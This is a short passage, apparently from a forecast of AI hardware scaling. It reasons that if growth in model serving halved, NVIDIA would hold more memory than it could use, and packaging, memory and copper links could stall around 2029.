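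The later dates in the table depend more on serving than on training. If people lost interest in models that no longer improved, and the growth of serving halved, NVIDIA would have more memory on order than it could use, and its suppliers would have little reason to build factories for the next kind of memory. Packaging, memory and copper links could then all stall around 2029, within months of each other. Multi-rack domains would have stalled earlier, and software and smaller transistors would still have other customers.
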